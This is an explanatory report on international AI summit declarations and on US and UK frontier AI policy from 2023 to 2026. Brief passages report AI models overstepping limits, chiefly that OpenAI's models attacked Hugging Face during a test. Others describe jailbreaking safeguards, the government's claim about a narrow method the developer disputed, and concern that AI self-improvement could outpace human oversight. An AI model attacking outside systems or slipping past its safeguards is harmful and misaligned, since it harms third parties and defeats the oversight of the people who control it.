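On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of company promises with a name similar to that of the Seoul commitments. At least nine companies and organisations took part. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

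One of the companies' two promises is to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI. Governments would use it to make policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The information is worth having because only the companies can see what millions of people ask their models to do.

The other promise is to improve testing in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected. Organisations and governments would build datasets, benchmarks and expertise together, while each company would keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods (Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called it the first requirement of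 its kind, "albeit nonbinding", and credited it to years of research and advocacy.

The Seoul commitments were about severe dangers, whereas the New Delhi promises concern how useful a model is and to whom. No test result under the New Delhi promises would oblige a company to delay a release. If a test showed that a model answers farmers badly in Marathi, for example, the developer would learn about a weakness in its product and perhaps about a market.

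The two kinds of test could overlap. A developer could check whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English also refuses in Tamil, and a failure would matter to everyone. But the published wording is about the "effectiveness" of AI systems, so a company could keep its promise without running such a check.

All five American companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, which the new promises do not cancel. The new promises are easier to keep, and breaches are harder to prove, because the published descriptions give no deadline and no minimum amount of data or testing. A company that released one usage report and one Hindi benchmark could reasonably claim to have kept them.

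### The four declarations side by side

The table uses the ministers' statement for Seoul, because the leaders' declaration there was much more general.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 (ministers) | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries endorsing | 28 | 27 | 58 | 87 on the embassy's list |
| Catastrophic harm | Named as possible | "Severe" risks only | Absent | Absent |
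| Loss of control | Named, cautiously | Described through examples of model behaviour | Absent | Absent |
| Testing by developers | Yes, as part of their responsibility | Indirectly, through outside evaluations that governments promote | No | No |
| Deadline | Another meeting in 2024 | Proposals on thresholds before Paris | None | None |
| New body | None, but support for a research network | None, but cooperation between safety institutes | Public-interest AI platform, energy observatory | Several voluntary platforms and networks |

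The need for more countries to agree can't fully explain why the texts grew vaguer. Nearly all the countries that accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023 were also on the New Delhi list, and the governments that joined since have not publicly objected to it. The hosts and the American administration also changed, and either change could account for the loss of that language on its own.

A government also does not withdraw its earlier recognition of catastrophic risk by leaving it out of a later statement, and it may feel that recognising the risk once is enough. But no signatory in New Delhi faced any pressure to report what it had done about that risk since Bletchley. Only the Seoul ministers ever set a date for substantive work. They missed it, and neither host since then has asked for another.

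### Switzerland's plans for Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre, back to back with the AI for Good Global Summit, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, holds AI for Good every year. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, said he wanted to build "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, which the summits have so far lacked.

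The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) returns safety to the official priorities in a modest form, as the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Because the phrase refers to use, a summit could address it by discussing only hospitals, schools and employers, without considering which models companies should build. In June 2025 the Federal Council had also hoped to highlight international law and fundamental rights, but the two priorities of 2026 no longer mention them.

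Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider led the negotiations among 55 countries on the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, he recommended the convention to all countries that value those principles. The Swiss government wants the Geneva summit to produce partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches with a lasting effect, but has not said that it wants a treaty. It has asked its delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, to find the people and ideas for these efforts.

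The budget of about 6 million francs may also limit the event. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported that the organisers would do without a meeting of heads of state and government to save money, and would ask companies to contribute. In February President Guy Parmelin had said that Switzerland was ready to welcome global leaders (Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026)), so the organisers may have scaled back the plan since. The summit would get less press coverage with fewer leaders present, but its text need not be weaker, since ministers endorsed the most specific text in the series, at Seoul.

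### The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Geneva summit will take place at Palexpo, where the UN has already held a rival forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue by resolution, and its first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counted delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), put the number above 170, and Tanner and colleagues wrote that all 193 member states took part. The UN's figure is the safest to use, and it also appears in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, which adds that more than 60 ministers attended.

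The Dialogue gave safety a clearer place than the New Delhi summit had. "Safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" was one of its four themes, alongside the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights and oversight. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, warned beforehand that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt (UN News, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). Britain had started the summits partly because no other forum was dealing with such warnings, but by 2026 delegates were more likely to hear them at the UN.

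The Dialogue's co-chairs also went further than New Delhi on poorer countries. They saw growing agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone" (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). A country can get access by renting a foreign model, but to influence how that model develops, it also needs engineers, data, computing power and regulators who understand the technology.

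The United States attended "at the working level", according to Tanner and colleagues, and sent an adviser from Kratsios's office to speak about adoption and economic growth. In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) complained that the Americans and the Chinese were only "technically in the room" and held back from collective commitments. He also quoted Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative, a digital rights alliance, who said that the summits and the Dialogue had produced few lasting mechanisms for joint action.

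Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The Dialogue avoided that problem in July by closing with a summary from its co-chairs. It meets again in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. Some experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Dialogue's current mandate ends with that New York meeting.

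The UN Security Council held a briefing on AI in September 2026. The Council can adopt binding resolutions, but a briefing imposes no obligations, and any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution. In July, the same experts had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly released models.

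After Paris, some European officials wanted to move the summits' work to the UN. The Swiss plan keeps the summit alongside the UN's work and draws on the UN agencies and delegations already in Geneva. Unlike the General Assembly, a summit host can gather a smaller group that is willing to go further, as Britain did with its testing agreement on the second day at Bletchley. Switzerland has not said whether it will do this.

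## The United States from 2023 to 2026

The United States endorsed the joint texts of three of the four summits and refused to endorse the one from Paris. Its own policy changed far more than its position at the summits. Joe Biden required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump ended the requirement on his first day back in office. In June 2026 Trump's administration barred foreigners from using one company's best models, and it did not fully lift the ban for more than two weeks.

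### Biden's executive order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The order covered privacy, civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Its most important provision for frontier AI required any company training a large enough model to tell the federal government about the training, its measures to protect the model from theft, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

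Computing power decided which models were large enough. The duty applied above 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or above 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which could in theory reach the training threshold in under twelve days. No model on the market in October 2023 was publicly known to have passed it, so the duty was aimed at the next generation.

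Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. The government could learn about a dangerous test result this way, but the order gave it no power to stop a release. Congress had not voted on the duty, so the next president could end it alone. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

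The order gave Kamala Harris a domestic record to present in London, and Biden told the State Department to work with allies on common standards. He also treated some foreign users as a risk, and told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The administration had hired more than 200 people for AI work by July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

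### The revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, which began a period devoted mostly to reducing regulation, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*. He took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own, as The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) noted.

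The government kept its testing institute under a new name, but companies no longer had to report their training runs and test results. What the government knew about unreleased models, and could share with other governments, therefore depended more on what companies chose to disclose.

In July 2025 the White House published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan describes "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in technology as a national security imperative. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in international diplomacy and security.

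On 23 July, Trump set out what that leadership would involve in the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), which states that the United States must ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Seven months later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios carried out this policy by offering foreign governments American systems and the money to buy them. Harris had also wanted American policy to be a model for the world, but she presented it alongside joint texts and a testing agreement. Under Trump's order, other countries would adopt American rules along with American products and would have little to negotiate besides the terms of sale.

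### Why the administration rejects international control

Kratsios told delegates in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Trump and his officials have given several reasons for this kind of resistance, some of which apply to frontier safety better than others.

Competition with China is the most frequent argument against AI regulation. In November 2025 Trump warned that China could "easily catch" the United States if American states kept writing separate rules, and he asked for a single federal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*. His argument is compatible with a strict federal law. It also doesn't obviously count against an international limit, because a limit that held both countries back equally would preserve the American lead. Rejecting such a limit on these grounds also requires believing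 that China would cheat and that nobody could detect it. This is a reasonable worry, since governments have not agreed on any method of checking compliance, but it is also a reason to work on one.

Trump and Vance also object that regulators restrict speech. Vance complained in Paris about European rules on misinformation, and in July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits what models federal agencies may buy. In November he accused some states of trying to build ideas about diversity into AI. These complaints are about the opinions and facts in a model's answers, and have little bearing on a test of whether a model can help someone break into a power station.

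The third reason is distrust of the people who ask for rules. Vance told the Paris audience that dominant companies often want regulation to protect themselves. In September 2026, he said that so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him a bit like a "Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. In the same remarks, he said there were "obviously risks to AI".

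### The cybersecurity order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. OpenAI announced a model with similar skills, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, these two models reshaped the administration's approach. Officials worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks spent months arguing with colleagues who feared safety reviews would slow the industry.

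Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House called off a signing ceremony for the order in late May after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. It had already invited company heads to the Oval Office. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted", and Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order, which allows the government 30 days with a new model, down from a reported 90 in earlier drafts.

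Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, several agencies are to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects secret networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may request this assessment while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other partner, and the two choose together which partners receive it next. Participation is voluntary for developers, and Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

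The NSA bases its threshold on capability, whereas Biden based his on computing power. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop capability thresholds together, but the NSA's covers only cyber skills and is classified, so foreign governments cannot compare their own with it. The order, which refers to an "America First cybersecurity effort", has no provision for sharing results with allies.

### The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models

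Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had gone on general sale that week with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 is a version for selected users with some of those safeguards removed. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

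This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* noted that earlier controls had focused on the chips and tools needed to build AI. Foreigners had until then been free to use the finished models.

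The government was worried about jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen only "verbal evidence" of one narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read software and fix the flaws. It said that other companies' models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress set a fair and transparent process.

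Restricting access by nationality was a crude response to a jailbreak. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, while a British or German bank lost a tool for finding weaknesses in its own defences. The administration probably chose export controls because it already had the power to impose them. The order of 2 June did not prevent this, since it only rules out treating the order itself as a basis for licensing.

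The episode shocked US allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but when Keir Starmer's government asked for an exemption, Washington said there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that Europe was too dependent but disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European effort on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

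The administration eased its controls in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Their foreign employees could use it too. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers, at the government's request. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both Anthropic models.

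At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports these promises and the company's hope that they might become a template for "global coordination". When Axios published *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department.

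The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for trusted partners to help design such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The week before the controls ended, while the United States was still keeping them from using the most advanced AI systems, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for AI and critical minerals. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members call trustworthy systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity".

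### The calls to "pace the frontier" and Trump's reply

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the call, as did Musk, who had helped to delay a much milder measure in May.

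Trump answered two days later on social media. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. He said that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He also claimed that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

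CBS News could not tell which rules he meant. He could plausibly have meant the June directive, which shows that the claim had some basis. But export controls govern who may receive a technology. They would not stop an American company from training a model in the United States that its own staff could not control, which was closer to what worried Amodei. Under Trump's argument, other countries would also have to rely on the judgement of a president they did not elect and who will leave office in January 2029.

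AI had become a political problem for Trump by then. The Korea Times noted that many voters opposed new data centres and feared for jobs and schools, with midterm elections due in November. But share prices slipped the morning after the weekend of calls for a slowdown, because investors expected weaker demand for chips and construction.

### The White House Accord and the months after it

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Scripps News (2026) described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

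Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would check it again. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

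The external audit is the most valuable part, since companies otherwise assess themselves. Its value will depend on details the signatories left open. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they did not name a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company can apparently choose its own. None of the four layers involves a government, American or foreign, or sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. Setting such a level was the main promise companies made in Seoul.

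The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. He had said in July 2025 that he could not stand the word "artificial". The change matters to diplomats because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and most other governments still write "AI". Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI mainly as a national security issue.

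By November Trump's tone had softened. In an interview days after the midterm elections, he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails," and said he was open to working on them with Democrats. He named no specific safeguard. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports his condition that rules must not leave the country far behind China, where he claimed companies face no comparable limits, although China does regulate AI services offered to its public. Three weeks after the interview, the Associated Press was still quoting his September post as his position on international guardrails.

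### A break with Biden or the same concern pursued alone

Some observers see Trump's policy as a break with the Biden years. Others think both administrations have worried about much the same security risks, but that Trump prefers to deal with them alone or with one partner at a time. A comparison of the three main instruments gives some support to each view.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
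|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Strong cyber skills, by a classified test | Frontier models of six companies |
| What developers do | Report training, security and test results | Offer the government up to 30 days of early access | Monitor models and hire outside auditors |
| Binding on developers | Yes | No | No |
| Who assesses the risk | Developers, who report to the government | NSA, with other agencies | Company teams and auditors |
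| Work with other governments | Common standards with allies | None mentioned | None in the four layers |

The case for a break in US policy is strongest for 2025. Trump removed a legal duty without replacing it, refused to sign the Paris text, and dropped the concern with discrimination and workers that Harris had made part of "safety". The headline of Cameron (2026), *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, also implies a break, because the June order could only be a drastic shift towards security reviews if the administration had earlier moved away from them.

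Supporters of the other view can point to Biden's own record. He justified his reporting requirement on national defence grounds, planned to monitor foreign customers of American cloud companies, and restricted exports of advanced chips. Six days before leaving office, he wrote in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (Biden, 2025) that the country could not take its lead for granted and would not let itself "be out-built". His administration also relied on voluntary promises by companies, much as the Accord does. Trump's government, meanwhile, has accepted some cooperation on risk. In September 2026 it agreed with Beijing to set up a dialogue and a channel for incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

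Neither view fits the whole period. The government had not replaced the reporting duty when Mythos appeared, which suggests that concern about dangerous models had faded and that the model's alarming skills revived it. Since then, Trump's officials have worried about much the same misuse of AI in cyberattacks as Biden's did, and in June 2026 they went further than Biden had by taking a model off the market.

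The break between the Biden and Trump administrations has lasted longer in how the United States treats its partners. Biden's government joined the testing agreement at Bletchley, but Trump's government refused a request from Britain, the summit's host, to keep using a model that the British institute had helped to test. Funding also reflects this break. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The NSA runs classified tests outside that budget, but the June order gives allies no right to see the results.

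## The United Kingdom from 2023 to 2026

Britain's testing institute saw Fable 5 before its launch, but the British government had no say over who could use the model afterwards. Britain also had no law regulating the companies that build such systems, although the Labour Party had promised one in 2024. Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham have all governed without one. Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wants an international agreement first.

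### From existing regulators to a promised law

Under the Conservatives, Britain mainly regulated how AI was used. By 2022 ministers had told existing regulators to take a light-touch approach and had chosen not to regulate the technology directly, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The data protection regulator could act if a company misused personal data, for example, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether a new model was safe to release. After ChatGPT appeared, Sunak hosted a summit and set up a testing institute, but he had placed no new legal duties on frontier developers when he left office in July 2024.

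In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised to fill the gap with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted this promise back at the party. The proposal was narrower than the EU's AI Act, which also regulates how employers, banks and public bodies use AI.

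By September 2024 Starmer's government was drafting an AI bill. A report from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, advised the government to give existing regulators more money and expertise rather than create a new one for AI. These regulators often lacked the resources and powers to deal with AI-specific risks, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. The report drew on consultations with staff at Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, companies that the law might have covered.

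They also wanted the AI Safety Institute to remain a scientific body, whereas the LabourList article proposed making it the regulator. Companies let the institute test their models voluntarily, and they may be more open with scientists than with inspectors who can fine them. But a scientific body without legal powers can do little when a company refuses to cooperate.

### The growth agenda and the missing bill

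In January 2025 the government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which put economic growth first. In February Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He hoped that AI would end a decade of slow growth and make the state smaller and more efficient. He acknowledged the risks and argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. To address the risks, he relied on research and testing by the institute, which he renamed in the same speech.

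In September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit, the British and US governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal and advertised £150 billion of future investment in Britain, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). By July 2026 the deal was reportedly on hold.

The bill had not appeared by December 2025, when the LabourList article blamed "competing priorities". In September 2026 members of the House of Lords were complaining about its absence, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress under Burnham either. The manifesto had set no date, and the next election need not be held before 2029, so Labour still has time to keep its promise.

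Ministers do not seem to have fully explained the delay, but they have given three reasons for the policies they pursued instead. Kyle cited growth. The government has also said, and repeated in November 2026, that specialist regulators already do much of the work of regulating AI. The third reason is that AI risks cross borders. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office said that "no country can tackle them alone" and that it wanted to base its decisions on evidence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. This reason supports Burnham's present plan but does not explain the earlier delay well, because the risks crossed borders just as much when Labour wrote its manifesto.

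### How far dependence on the United States explains the delay

The promised law would have covered only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or American-owned. It would have been an obvious target for the complaint about foreign regulation that JD Vance made in Paris. The British government was seeking American investment and relief from Trump's tariffs, so it had good reason to avoid that dispute.

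Britain also depends on the companies for information. The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 and was the only government body outside the United States to do so, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. No law entitled it to that access. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute and Anthropic still worked closely together, and that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This dependence is a reason to avoid antagonising the companies, but also a reason to legislate, because a legal duty to provide access would make Britain less reliant on their goodwill.

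The government has tried to become less dependent. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that it was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI, with £500 million for British companies and £1.1 billion for hardware (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This is about a hundredth of the figure advertised with the Tech Prosperity Deal, though public money is hard to compare with promises of private investment. Military ties have meanwhile grown closer. On 22 September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems, and War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) noted that some British policymakers worried about relying more heavily on an untrustworthy ally.

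However, the wish to keep American goodwill may not have been the main obstacle to a bill. That obstacle should have weakened by the summer of 2026, when the investment deal had stalled and Washington had refused Britain's request to keep using Fable 5, but Burnham's government still introduced no bill. By October it was only considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

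Domestic politics is another possible explanation. AI and copyright had dominated the final stages of a long parliamentary fight over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, so ministers could expect any AI bill to take a lot of time. Dependence on the United States probably made the promised law look risky, and the growth agenda made it easy to postpone. No published document shows that ministers dropped it at American request.

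### Burnham's late conversion

The government was looking for partners elsewhere before Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). In July the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, compared AI with nuclear technology, on which governments had agreed safety principles only after the bombing of Japan. She wrote that governments could not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima" (The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026)).

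Burnham took office later that month. His team did not see AI as a priority in itself, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. According to a Politico report retold by the Greek news site enikos.gr, a week into the job he posted a video asking whether AI could build a train, which people in the technology industry mocked. The site also mentioned that Kendall's ministry was abolished that summer. Burnham admitted that colleagues had to persuade him to give AI its own minister in the Cabinet. The post went to Kanishka Narayan.

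In September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work towards a global agreement on AI. Around the same time 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined them, but Britain did not. This is odd for a government that wanted to lead such countries. British officials may have wanted to speak to Washington before choosing a side, though the government has not said so.

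A cyberattack in late November made the subject urgent for Burnham. It forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who they were. He told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, he gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from more attacks and how much from better reporting.

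### The AI Security Institute's letter of 29 November

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a warning from the institute's directors, is dated the day before Burnham was due to face a parliamentary committee. According to Politico's sources, he had asked them for their most serious concerns in time for that hearing. The letter was never meant to be a balanced survey of AI's risks and benefits, though this does not make its concerns wrong.

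Their argument starts from the fact that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. If a model writes much of the code and runs many of the experiments for its successor, the successor may be better at this work and speed up the next round. Companies could eventually hand the whole process over to AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

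They also wrote that the methods developers use to keep models under control have "significant limitations", and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They concluded, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them.

Some of the supporting evidence concerns cyberattacks. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. If a quantity doubles every *T* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

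2^(12/*T*).

A doubling time of eight months therefore means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and one of five months means about 5.3 times.

These numbers support the claim that models are improving quickly. They do not show that models are close to designing their successors, because finding flaws in software is only loosely related to AI research. There seems to be no similar measurement of how fast oversight is improving, so the directors had to judge the gap between model progress and oversight, and their uncertainty is appropriate. A lack of evidence that safety methods will work is weaker than evidence that they will fail, but it is a good reason not to rely on them.

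Burnham read the directors' caveat aloud to MPs, but he made a stronger claim himself, that the world had reached a "tipping point". His office left the words "highly uncertain" out of its press release.

### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

Burnham spoke on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda during Britain's presidency in 2027, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November that year. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. The recent Budget had provided another £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI and defending schools, hospitals and councils from cyberattacks.

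The compact would rest on four "guardrails", and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes each in one sentence. The last column of the table below lists questions negotiators would have to answer before anyone could check compliance.

| Guardrail | What Burnham asks for | Closest existing measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can notice problems and step in | Company safety frameworks | Which tests would prove this, and at what stage of development |
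| Transparency | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Voluntary company reports | What counts as an incident, who hears of it and how soon |
| Independent checks | Outside experts confirm that developers manage the risks | External audits under the White House Accord, testing by government institutes | Who chooses the experts and what they may see |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors" | The voluntary initiatives of New Delhi | How to restrict misuse without shutting out honest users |

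The first guardrail would bring loss of control back into an international text, after the Paris and New Delhi declarations left it out. Burnham told MPs that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development, which would presumably include a company's internal use of models to build new ones. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not cover that use. If a company uses an unreleased model to design its successor, outsiders may learn of a problem only after several rounds of work.

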